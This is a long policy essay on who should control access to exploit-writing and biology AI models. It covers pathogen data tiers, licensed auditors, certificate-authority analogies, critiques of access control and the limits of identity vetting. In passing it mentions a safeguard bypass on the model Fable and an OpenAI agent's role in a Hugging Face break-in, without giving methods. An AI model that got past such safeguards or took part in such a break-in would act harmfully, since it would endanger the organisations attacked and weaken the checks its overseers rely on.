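Whoever writes a published rule still controls it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics to write the rules. The board would control newly created data used to train biological models, which is an earlier point of control than access to a finished model.

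There is some evidence that controlling data works. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genetic sequences, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals and plants, and the model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of Bloomfield's colleagues then trained it further on viruses that infect humans, and it became better at predicting both their sequences and variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity. Removing the data therefore helps only if attackers can't easily get it elsewhere.

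The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs).

| Level | What the data could teach a model | Main control on users |
|---|---|---|
| BDL‑0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL‑1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL‑2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive or avoid detection | Accredited identity, with hardware keys |
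| BDL‑3 | What makes human viruses spread, cause severe disease, or resist immunity and treatment | Approval of the particular use, inside a secure research environment |
| BDL‑4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

In a secure research environment, scientists run their programs where the data is held and take away only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY already handles health records this way, though not at the scale that training a large AI model requires. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. They concede that some models predict how well a virus will do from its sequence alone, without the laboratory measurements that their upper levels protect. If such models become common, they would have to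 redraw the levels.

Much of the institutional design would suit a body that decides who may use a model. Scientists would classify their projects with a simple tool before collecting data. A local or regional committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most worrying types of experiment. Scientists could appeal unfavorable decisions to an independent body. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as government-funded ones.

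Bloomfield and colleagues designed these steps to avoid problems seen at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Committees of NIH employees decide who may see human genetic data. They can take months, some scientists find their decisions arbitrary or obscure, and refused applicants have little or no chance of appeal. So a committee with experts, rules and a public mission can still frustrate applicants about as much as a company's support desk would.

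The other lesson from research oversight is that vague rules produce uneven decisions. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise American policy for asking scientists whether they "reasonably anticipated" that an experiment would make a pathogen more infectious. Yet their own definitions of BDL‑1 to BDL‑4 all use the same phrase to describe what data would teach a model. They expect the board to replace these phrases with lists of virus families, data types and quantities, and the scheme's fairness depends on the board finishing that work.

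### Licensed auditors for the developers

The proposals closest to becoming law are two bills from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Under both, the government would license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that check developers against set standards. The first bill, a June draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, made the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) responsible for licensing. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

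The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, is narrower. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), only "very large" developers would need an IVO, meaning those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The text of the bill, which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), lays out a cycle:

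1. The developer opens its unredacted records, systems and staff to the IVO, which assesses whether the company's safeguards reduce catastrophic risk enough.
2. At least every six months, the IVO reports to the developer and a new Commerce under secretary at the same time. Its lead assessor certifies that it has no conflict of interest.
3. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate.
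4. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.
5. The Secretary can then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding or for 90 days on a full written one.

An emergency order under the bill would differ greatly from the letter that Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have to state the basis for the order and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would bear the burden of proof, and could then go to court. The bill also sets a high threshold of catastrophic risk, which means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If the bypass of Fable's safeguards was as narrow as Alex Stamos believed, it probably would not have met that threshold.

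Supporters like the bill's flexibility. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers licensed assessors to detailed technical standards that Congress would have to keep updating. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, praises the bill for letting competing verifiers improve their methods while the government keeps the power to revoke a licence. Fathom has a stake in the idea, as one of its staff claims in a Washington Examiner opinion article, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, that the organisation developed it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

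Under both bills, IVOs assess developers but not recipients, which leaves a gap for selective access. An IVO could assess whether Anthropic's customer checks work, since those checks are among the company's safeguards. But it couldn't tell Anthropic to admit a particular hospital, and the hospital couldn't complain to the IVO.

Others think the bills also demand too little before release. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that neither bill requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before it reaches the public. He wants mandatory vetting of frontier models by CAISI or by IVOs, and staged release in which trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get access first. He doesn't say who would choose these defenders. ARI's *After Mythos* argues that Anthropic's restraint over Mythos was responsible but voluntary, so the next developer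 could act differently. It proposes that developers present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and that independent assessors check it.

### What web certificates can teach

An auditor who examines developers can't vouch for an unknown person applying for access. Toh and Jain compare the independent bodies they want to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes technical standards for the internet. A standards body writes rules, but someone still has to apply them to each applicant. Web certificate authorities have done similar work since the 1990s.

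When someone opens a bank's website, the browser needs to know that it has reached the bank and not an impostor. The browser's maker has probably never dealt with the bank, so both rely on a certificate authority:

1. The bank asks an authority for a certificate and proves that it controls the web address, for example by placing a file on the site. The authority signs a certificate that ties the address to a cryptographic key.
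2. The browser accepts the certificate if the authority is on a list that the browser's maker keeps. Authorities and browser makers publish common rules, and outside auditors check the authorities against them.
3. If a thief steals the key, the authority can revoke the certificate. Browsers often proceed when they can't find out whether a certificate is still valid, so the industry has turned to shorter lifetimes. New certificates can last at most 200 days since March 2026, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029.
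4. Authorities record new certificates in public logs that nobody can quietly edit. The bank can search these for certificates in its name that it never requested.

Google engineers developed the logs after a series of failures, the worst of them at DigiNotar, a Dutch authority. In 2011 an intruder used its systems to issue more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. Somebody then used that certificate to impersonate Google to people in Iran, and investigators found that about 300,000 internet addresses had probably been exposed. DigiNotar had discovered the break-in weeks earlier and cancelled the false certificates it knew about, but it did not tell the public. When the Google certificate came to light, browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, the Dutch government took over its operations because official websites depended on it, and the company went bankrupt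 within a month.

The comparison with web certificate authorities holds in several ways. An outside body can check applicants against published rules, and many companies can accept the same credential. Credentials should expire quickly, because revocation is unreliable. The DigiNotar case also shows that an authority will be tempted to hide its mistakes, so outsiders need records they can search themselves.

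The comparison with web certificates also has important limits. A machine can check in seconds whether someone controls a web address, but the certificate doesn't show that the owner is honest, and fraudulent shopping sites have valid certificates too. An access body would have to judge whether a person has permission to attack a system and is likely to stay within that permission. Certificate logs can be public because websites are public, but a public list of people with access to Mythos would help thieves choose targets. An applicant could search for credentials in its own name, while outsiders might see only totals. Revocation would also be less effective, because a browser can reject a revoked certificate but nobody can recall an exploit that a model has already written.

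The web's certificate system also leaves power with private organisations, since Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decide which authorities their browsers trust. In an access scheme, OpenAI and Anthropic would have that role, and each could stop accepting the independent body's credentials whenever it disagreed. Supporters of an independent body who object to companies as gatekeepers would need a law, or at least a binding contract, to prevent that.

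### A contractor in Nairobi applies

Nobody has yet built an access body of this kind. Vogt's *Trusted AI Access Infrastructure* describes an early research project on something close to it, in which reviewers would check the person, the organisation and the intended use before the developer sets the scope of access. Vogt still lists as open questions whether AI companies would trust an outsider's judgement and who would pay. But the existing proposals can be combined to show how one application could work.

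Suppose several governments have set up an access body, and the main developers have agreed to honour its credentials. A twelve-person security firm in Nairobi tests a Kenyan hospital's systems. The firm wants a model that can write exploits so it can prove which flaws are dangerous and check the hospital's repairs.

The firm submits its business registration, identity documents for the four employees who will use the model, their professional certificates, and a report from an earlier job with the client's details removed. The most important document is a letter from the hospital specifying which systems the firm may test and when. A reviewer confirms the letter by calling the hospital on a number the firm did not supply. The published rules list Kenyan equivalents for American and British documents, so the firm does not have to prove what its certificates mean.

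The body has ten working days to decide. It approves exploit work on the patient records system and the appointments website, but refuses it for the infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to patients. In its written decision, it cites the rule against testing equipment in clinical use and explains that using a separate test bench would satisfy the rule. OpenAI doesn't give rejected applicants this much explanation.

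The firm appeals because it forgot to mention that it already has two spare pumps in a workshop with no network connection. A panel whose members took no part in the first decision reviews photographs and a network diagram, and approves the work. The panel publishes a summary without names so that other firms with spare pumps will know to describe them.

The credential covers the listed systems and expires after six months or at the end of the hospital's contract, whichever comes first. To renew it, the firm sends a new letter from the hospital and an updated staff list. The body doesn't repeat checks on facts that haven't changed.

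In the fourth month, a developer notices that one of the firm's accounts has asked for an exploit against an address outside the hospital's list. It suspends the account at once, since waiting for a committee would give an intruder time to work, and informs the body within a day. The body finds that a former employee kept a security key. It cancels that person's credential, tells the other developers, and lets the three remaining testers continue. If the developer had been wrong, the same review would have set a deadline for restoring the firm's account. The developer would have to show the body enough of the log to justify the suspension, and it would be hard to do that without exposing the hospital's data.

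The body couldn't protect the firm from the American government. The firm's testers are foreign nationals, so a directive like the one in June would have cut them off regardless of their credentials. An independent body can make access fairer only within the limits the developer's home government allows, unless that government has agreed to be bound as well.

### Cost, delay, capture and expertise

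Someone has to read the Nairobi firm's documents and make a phone call, so checking its file would cost far more than an automated identity check. Web certificates became free for most sites when a non-profit, Let's Encrypt, automated the process and found sponsors. An access body could automate renewals, but a person would still have to judge a hospital's letter. If applicants paid the full cost, volunteers and small firms would drop out. Bloomfield and colleagues face the same difficulty with secure research environments, and want public money to build them and user fees to help run them.

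Delay is a serious objection because developers release new models every few months. Sexton notes that agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to act, and even Anthropic's reviews for its middle tier were running past the two-week target. Deadlines would help, but De Mooy's release by default for models can't simply be extended to people, because an attacker with a plausible file could apply during a busy period and wait for the deadline to pass. If the deadline on an application is missed, the case should instead go to a senior reviewer, and the applicant should be allowed to use a lower tier in the meantime.

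Capture by industry is most likely where the auditor depends on the company it checks. Under the FRONTIER Act, very large developers would hire their own IVOs, and Sexton warns that such auditors could become rubber stamps. Competition between verifiers, which Fathom counts as an advantage, could make this worse if developers choose the most lenient one. The bill's defences include a conflict-of-interest certificate and a yearly report from Congress's audit office on how independent IVOs are. The strongest is probably the under secretary's power to order a further assessment to check an IVO's findings, since this could expose a lenient auditor. CAISI wouldn't depend on fees from the companies, but it answers to the White House, and Sexton acknowledges that a future administration could use release decisions for purposes other than safety.

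A lack of expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. ARI argues that there is no independent private market for checking frontier models yet, so the government should do the work first and hand parts of it to approved private firms as they develop, while keeping the power to step in. But CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, which Sexton considers too small for systematic testing, and he wants at least $100 million a year. The June draft would have authorised that amount for three years, along with special authority to hire technical experts, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The FRONTIER Act leaves more to the market. A developer's duty to hire an IVO begins up to a year after the government licenses one with the capacity to do the work, so the duty never starts if no qualified firm comes forward.

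A body that checks recipients would need less new expertise than one that checks models. Accreditation bodies such as CREST already assess security testing firms, and Anthropic accepts their judgement as evidence. Governments could therefore begin by checking security contractors, before anyone has settled how to audit a frontier model.

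## The case against relying on access control

Even a well-run scheme for checking security contractors would leave attackers free to use some other model, so some people doubt that access control should be the main tool. Few of them want to abolish the checks, which they think can delay attackers for a while. But they think a government that relies on checks will neglect defences that work whatever model the attacker has.

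Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue against relying on access control in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They borrow the term *nonproliferation* from nuclear arms control to describe efforts to stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading, and call this approach "brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint". They grant that restricting access might help in the short run, but they prioritize resilience, a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They had already recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risk in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Institute. Other critics reach similar conclusions by different arguments, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

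### Dangerous skills spread anyway

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, bases her argument on the difference between policies that target the best current model and those that target a fixed level of skill. Training the best model costs more every year, so only a few companies can do it and a government can keep track of them. But once one developer reaches a given level, such as the skill to help a novice attack the US power grid, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Toner says that work which once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Rules meant to keep hacking and bioweapon skills from criminals target a fixed level, which keeps getting cheaper to reach.

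She imagines a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Kapoor and Narayanan expect the same escalation with AI, which has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. A government determined to contain a skill would have to restrict downloadable weights, then ordinary paid access to capable models, and then do the same for the next technology. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds that controlling how models spread gets harder as more developers can build them. *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (Castro, 2026) points out that American companies would bear the cost of compliance while foreign open-weight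 models stayed online. A software maintainer would then have to apply for access to an American model, while an attacker could download a foreign one.

Progress in open models defeats access control only if those models soon reach the dangerous skill itself. They could be slightly behind restricted models on general tests but far behind at writing exploits. Access control also fails only if attackers can run the open models well enough to use the skill, and if defenders gain little in the meantime.

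Supporters of access control can accept most of this and reply that they only want a delay. Toner also values delay. She calls the interval between a skill's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she favours limited, targeted efforts to lengthen it, including the current practice of keeping new models private for a time. That puts her much closer to IAPS than her title suggests, though they still disagree about where most of the effort should go. Some people also argue that defenders with the newest model can always beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this works to some extent in some cases, which sounds right, since a better model doesn't help a hospital that hasn't patched its software.

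She also admits that her own strategy could fail if someone discovers a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. The buffer would then vanish, and defensive projects that need years would fail along with the access rules.

### A gate gives power to whoever holds it

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, would object to a government list even if it kept attackers out. Combs reports in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* that when OpenAI limited GPT‑5.6 at the administration's request, FIRE's legislative counsel, John Coleman, called it a "power grab" that would leave a few people in control of a powerful expressive technology without democratic accountability.

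In The National's *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (2026), Coleman argued that people who develop and use AI keep their First Amendment rights, including the rights to share and receive information, to speak anonymously and to be free from compelled speech. A list of approved users cuts everyone else off from information. An identity check also ends anonymity, so FIRE's objection extends beyond a single list to verified access more broadly. Coleman added that nobody outside knew what factors officials were using.

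His constitutional claim would succeed only if courts treated offering or using a model as protected expression and then found the government's reasons or procedures inadequate. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a study of the litigation risks, advises lawmakers to consider challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment before they legislate. The claim also applies only to the government, so Anthropic doesn't violate the First Amendment when it turns down an applicant.

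Coleman's political claim also covers companies, and it depends on gatekeepers being likely to misuse their discretion. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, predicts that a choke point built with good intentions will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says the present administration has already behaved this way. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for autonomous killing or for spying on Americans, and a court temporarily blocked the sanctions. EFF had filed a brief against the sanctions, so it isn't neutral, but at least one judge took the complaint seriously enough to grant the injunction. Castro observes that the dispute would have looked very different if the government could have held up all of Anthropic's commercial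 releases.

In the spring the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the White House cited national security and also doubted whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. This is awkward for the government, because it was acting as gatekeeper while worried partly about its own supply.

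Defenders of government control reply that somebody controls access to any model unless its weights are open. Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026) reports that in May more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asked for mandatory government review because "unelected elites" might otherwise gain too much control. Officials can also point out that they lifted the GPT‑5.6 limits by 8 July, less than two weeks after OpenAI announced them, and that the Commerce Department's testers had examined the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

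The worry about power therefore counts more clearly against secret discretion than against checks. Several people who share the worry draw the same conclusion. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, policy analysts who had supported the administration's earlier light-touch approach, write in Out of Control's *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* that the June directive centralised control over advanced computing. They ask Congress for a statute with clear standards, administered by civilian authorities. EFF accepts that real cyber risks may justify limited rules, provided they are rational and evenhanded.

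### The people outside the gate

AI companies often deny full access to their models and training data to independent researchers who have no relationship with them, and a longer customer list wouldn't fix this. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) contrasts these researchers with METR, a non-profit that tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release and receives computing credits from laboratories. By her figures, private owners also hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. The people best placed to check a company's safety claims therefore work for it or depend on its goodwill.

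Small security firms also lose out, because they wait for access while approved competitors work. EFF, citing the experts' open letter on the Commerce directive, adds that the controls kept security teams from finding flaws before adversaries with nearly equal models could exploit them.

In 2024 NTIA considered the open-science version of this argument and concluded that it had too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions for good. It recommended that the government collect evidence about what such models can do, compare it with thresholds of concern, and act if a model crossed them. Its review was about downloadable weights, so the conclusion doesn't bear directly on whether Anthropic should vet users of a hosted model.

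Companies now have models that can write working exploits with little help, which strengthens the argument for caution. Kapoor and Narayanan say open models are only months behind the best closed ones, which makes caution both more urgent and harder to enforce. There is also more evidence for openness, since Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate its break-in after a hosted one refused. The White House review reportedly exempts open models, so American policy is mostly where NTIA left it, but without the published thresholds NTIA wanted.

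Exclusion is a decisive objection to access control only if the people shut out have no adequate substitute and their lost work matters more than the attacks prevented. Defenders can fairly say that the excluded group has shrunk. Anthropic has let individuals apply for defensive work since October, and most honest users are better off being checked than refused. This addresses the freelance bug hunter's concern better than Hatheway's, because approval to analyse malware doesn't give a university access to training data or the computing power to repeat a company's tests. She wants governments and philanthropists to fund a network of independent institutes, which could exist alongside any system of tiered access.

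### A list doesn't change the model

A list of trusted recipients can also make people think they have dealt with a danger when they have only limited who has access to it. *Mythos-Class AI and the Governance Crisis*, one person's post on the EU discussion forum Futurium, calls restricted access "a policy choice, not a technical safeguard". The post lists ways that trust in a partner can break down, such as insiders, stolen logins, coercion or infiltration by a state.

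Toner has made a related point about models that nobody outside the company has received yet. In remarks reproduced by Encode, an AI policy group, she says many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Barriers to release do nothing about those risks, and they delay examination by outside experts. The break-in at Hugging Face fits her description, since the agent belonged to OpenAI and no check on customers would have stopped it.

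These examples show that an access list can fail. The claim that lists create false confidence also requires officials or managers to take fewer other precautions with the model once they have one. That is plausible but much harder to check, because it depends on how they allocate budgets and attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't look complacent about their customers, since they back their identity checks with logging, stricter logins and classifiers. Those safeguards are weaker evidence against complacency about internal use, which calls for controls on the developer's own staff and agents.

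The Futurium post promotes its author's own remedy, a "safety fuse" that would hold back every output until a separate, protected system had confirmed the user's authority, the approved purpose and the model's behavior. Somebody would still have to decide which purposes to approve, and whoever controlled the fuse would also be a gatekeeper.

### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has restricted access to a dual-use technology before. For decades its government classed encryption as a munition and required companies to get a licence to export strong versions. Vibe Agent Making's *The Dual-Use Problem Is a Trust-Architecture Problem* (2026), a blog post from a firm that promotes its own tool for logging what AI agents do, describes the effect on Netscape, an early web browser. Netscape shipped a domestic edition with 128-bit keys and an international one with 40-bit keys.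 Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the domestic edition had 2⁸⁸ times as many. Netscape acknowledged in its documentation that someone could break the weaker version in days. Most Americans reportedly used it anyway, because getting the strong one was so much trouble.

Under the rules, officials in 1994 let people export a textbook that printed complete encryption programs but required a licence to export a diskette containing the same code.

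Businesses wanted secure products that they could sell abroad, and strong encryption was already available outside the United States. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), which Congress had requested, described a conflict between the government's need to intercept foreign communications and the security needs of American firms. It recommended no ban on any encryption within the United States, policy made through open public discussion, and export controls "progressively relaxed but not eliminated" (Gilmore, *NRC Cryptography Report*, 1996). It also proposed laws against the criminal use of encryption, according to Washington Technology's *NRC Recommendations Could Enhance Security* (1996).

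The Clinton administration removed most of the controls on commercial encryption between 1996 and 2000. Court cases added pressure. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code, but said that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest. EFF, which had challenged the controls, now applies its slogan from that time, "code is speech", to AI models.

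The June directive on Fable and Mythos caused nearly the same problem Netscape had, because a rule aimed at foreigners also took access away from Americans. Export law also exempts software that its makers have widely disseminated, and Anthropic could plausibly have invoked that exemption, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. If the exemption also covers published weights, export controls would mainly restrict hosted models, which developers can monitor, and miss open models, which they can't.

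But encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Relaxing the controls made it harder for intelligence agencies to listen in, whereas attackers can use a model that writes exploits to harm third parties such as hospitals. Anthropic can also cut off a user of a model it hosts, but Netscape couldn't recall a browser from someone's computer. Open-weight models are more like encryption software because they can't be recalled either. They still require an expensive training run, though, while protesters in the encryption dispute could print an algorithm's code on a T-shirt.

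Vibe Agent Making describes a difference between encryption and AI that favours the critics. Officials in the 1990s could name the encryption algorithms they wanted to control, whereas Mythos acquired its hacking skill as a by-product of better coding and planning. A regulator trying to stop such skills at their source would therefore have to restrict general progress in AI. The 1990s encryption controls are good evidence that long-lasting controls on copyable software burden honest users without fully containing the software, but poor evidence about delaying access to a hosted service by a few months.

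### What could come first instead

| Candidate for the main tool | What it involves | Against an attacker with an open model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching and resilience | Test attacks on hospitals, schools and power grids; rewards for reporting flaws outside the technology industry; recovery plans | Still works | Many organisations have to pay for it, staff it and cooperate |
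| Checks at the point of harm | Screening of synthetic DNA orders, tracking of dangerous materials, monitoring of networks | Still works | A cyberattack needs no supplier who could refuse an order |
| Penalties for conduct | Prosecution or liability for people who use a model to do harm | Works if investigators can find the attacker | It comes after the damage and rarely reaches state hackers |
| Open release with monitoring | Published weights, regular tests of what models can do, action when one crosses a threshold | Accepts that attackers have open models | Nobody can withdraw weights that people have copied |

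Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence for resilience is the history of fuzzers, programs that find flaws in software by feeding it huge numbers of unexpected inputs. Fuzzers have outperformed people for years and anyone can download them, yet defenders have gained more from them than attackers, partly because defenders had deeper access to the systems under test. The early internet is a less favourable example. Teenagers brought down leading shopping sites, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might have reduced the harm. They also concede that the US government is bad at the patient lawmaking, funding and coordination that resilience requires, and that restrictions tempt officials because a president can impose them alone. This is a serious weakness in their case, because a water utility with nobody to run Mythos may have nobody to run a resilience programme either.

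The case for checks at the point of harm is strongest in biology. Someone with a model's instructions for making a pathogen still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and acquire practical skill, and a DNA supplier can refuse an order whichever model helped to write it. For cases these checks miss, Toner suggests stockpiled protective equipment, better disease monitoring and treatments that work against many viruses. In cybersecurity, the nearest equivalent is defending the victim's own network. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* predicts that, as models spread, the work will look more like fraud prevention than arms control, relying on hardened systems and constant monitoring.

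The case for penalties draws on American defamation and fraud law, which imposes liability after harm occurs. Castro uses that comparison to argue against pre-approval, though his recommendations are joint testing by government and companies, targeted safeguards and stronger cybersecurity. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a precedent from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein responded to the Oklahoma City bombing with a bill whose first draft would have criminalised posting any bomb-making information online. The version that eventually passed required that the offender had knowingly aided a crime. Penalties work better with some access control, however, because prosecutors must identify a culprit, and identity checks and access logs would help them do so when the attacker used a hosted model.

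Unlike a developer's monitoring of its customers, NTIA's monitoring tracks what open models can do and how risks change, not what individual users do. It could reveal that a threshold had been crossed, but this could help only with the next release.

Bernardi and colleagues seem right to present adaptation as a complement to access controls. No resilience programme will protect a rural hospital this month from anyone who can anonymously buy access to the best exploit-writing model. But patching, DNA screening and prosecution will keep working after open models catch up, so they have a stronger case for long-term funding.

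### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Researchers can measure how long open models take to match a restricted one at a dangerous task, and investigators can establish which models criminals use. If the lag were several years, the argument that skills spread despite restrictions would be much weaker. Companies could count how many honest applicants they refuse and how many approved ones misuse their access, and governments could test whether the utilities they help suffer fewer break-ins. Companies hold most of the data on refusals and misuse, so these questions may stay open if they don't publish it. Courts will have to decide whether using a model counts as protected speech, since measurement can't settle that question.

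Other disagreements would remain even with perfect data. People can agree on the odds of a catastrophic attack and still differ on how many researchers it is fair to restrict to prevent one. A person who thinks no official should have unreviewed power over an expressive tool won't change their mind just because officials have made sensible choices so far.

Kapoor and Narayanan also put the burden of proof on the government. They demand stronger reasons for a restriction when it responds to harm that hasn't happened, limits people who wouldn't cause it, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking. The June directive did all three. Someone who fears the first catastrophe more than a mistaken restriction would instead want the developer to show that a model is safe before anyone receives it.

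## Does checking who users are show what they will do?

A developer that vets applicants relies on dangerous people looking different from safe ones when they apply. If they usually don't, it matters much less whether a company, a government office or an independent body does the vetting, because all three would be judging from the same uninformative documents.

### Identity, organisation and purpose

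When a developer approves a security tester, it accepts that the tester is the person on the passport, that the tester's firm is the business it appears to be, and that the tester will use the model for the work described in the application. The evidence for these three claims varies a lot in quality.

User checks are best at establishing identity. An applicant who shows a passport and takes a live selfie must either own the passport or have a convincing forgery, and the developer can buy this check from a specialist company. But the check only establishes who applied, and someone else may use the account months later.

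For an organisation, the usual evidence is an entry in a business register, which shows that somebody registered a company but often not who controls it. In work published in 2012, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer can get a company that hides its owner. Posing as customers, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients. In nearly half of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. Firms that were told about the international rules were no more likely to follow them. Many countries have tightened their rules since, but a register entry is still weak evidence. Anthropic requires a small firm to have been registered for at least a year, which a patient attacker can meet by registering a company and waiting. Its demand for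 certified testers is harder to meet with a shell company.

Purpose is the weakest of the three because it concerns what someone will do later, which no document can establish. A letter from a hospital can show that a tester has honest work to do, but not that the tester will do nothing else with the model. The skills that make someone a credible applicant are also the ones an attacker needs. In December 2025 two American security professionals pleaded guilty over ransomware attacks on US companies. One had managed responses to break-ins, and the other had negotiated with ransomware gangs on behalf of victims. Both had real names and real employers, and either could have described a plausible defensive job on an application form. A single case can't show how common such people are, but a passport check would not stop them.

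*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points to a further difficulty with borrowing customer checks from other industries. Know-your-customer rules for AI were first proposed for companies that rent out computing power for training models. These companies have a few large, easily identified customers, each of whom commits to a long job. People who use a finished model send huge numbers of small requests, many of them generated by programs. A developer can't ask for a separate explanation of each of 40,000 automated requests, the way it could for one three-month training run.

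### Ten attackers among ten thousand applicants

As an invented example, suppose 10,000 people apply for access and 10 of them are malicious. The developer's vetting catches 90% of the malicious applicants and refuses 2% of the honest ones. It stops nine attackers, admits one, and turns away about 200 honest people.

Each row after the top one changes a single number and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Hostile users with access | Honest people refused |
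|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 |
| Vetting catches 99% of malicious applicants | 0.1 on average | 200 |
| Vetting wrongly refuses 0.5% of honest applicants | 1 | 50 |
| Each malicious applicant tries ten times under new names | 6 or 7 | 200 |
| Thieves take over one in every thousand approved accounts | 11 | 200 |

Honest applicants so outnumber malicious ones that the number of refusals depends almost entirely on how often honest applicants are wrongly refused. This also makes a refusal poor evidence of bad intent. Of the 209 or so people the developer turns away, only nine are malicious, so suspecting all of them would be a mistake in about 22 cases out of 23.

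For security, the bottom two rows matter more than the catch rate that gatekeepers try to improve. Even perfect vetting would remove only one of the 11 hostile users in the last row, because the other ten use honest people's accounts. The row on repeated attempts assumes that each new name has an independent 90% chance of rejection. A developer that recognised a returning face or device would catch more repeat applicants, which is a good reason to require documents that are hard to replace.

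The example leaves out how much harm each hostile user could do. Admitting one hostile user in order to serve 9,790 honest people might be acceptable for a tier that only confirms known flaws, but not for a model that writes complete attack chains. The example also treats the 90% catch rate as known. In practice it would be the hardest number in the example to measure, because a developer can count the applicants it refuses and review some of those decisions, but it can't count the attackers it admitted and never noticed.

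### The record in banking and synthetic DNA

Banks have checked customers for decades, so their results give some idea of what to expect from checking AI users. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol, the EU's police agency, later put the share of criminal profits that EU authorities finally confiscated at 1.1%. Ronald Pol, a policy researcher, calculated in 2020 that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system recovers about $3 billion of some $3 trillion a year, or 0.1%, and costs banks and other businesses more than $300 billion.

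Each estimate divides recorded seizures by a guess at total criminal income, which nobody can observe directly. Even if the real total were a tenth of the UN's figure, the share seized would be only about 2%. A more serious objection is that seizures don't measure deterrence. Some criminals may never open an account because they would have to show identification, and these figures don't count them. The estimates also reflect the work of police and courts, so they don't show how much customer checks contribute.

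Banks have more information than AI developers because they see the suspicious payments themselves, and the law obliges them to report what they find. If launderers still move nearly all their money, many of them probably have valid documents and real companies. Developers have one advantage over banks, since very few companies offer models at the level of Mythos, whereas a launderer refused by one bank can try thousands of others. That advantage will shrink as more developers catch up.

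Companies that make synthetic DNA face a problem closer to the one in AI, because a customer could use the product to build a pathogen. Responsible suppliers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and also check who is buying. Much of this screening is voluntary, under a protocol that members of an industry consortium agree to follow. In 2024 Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported that it had placed disguised orders for pieces of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and that 36 of them shipped the pieces.

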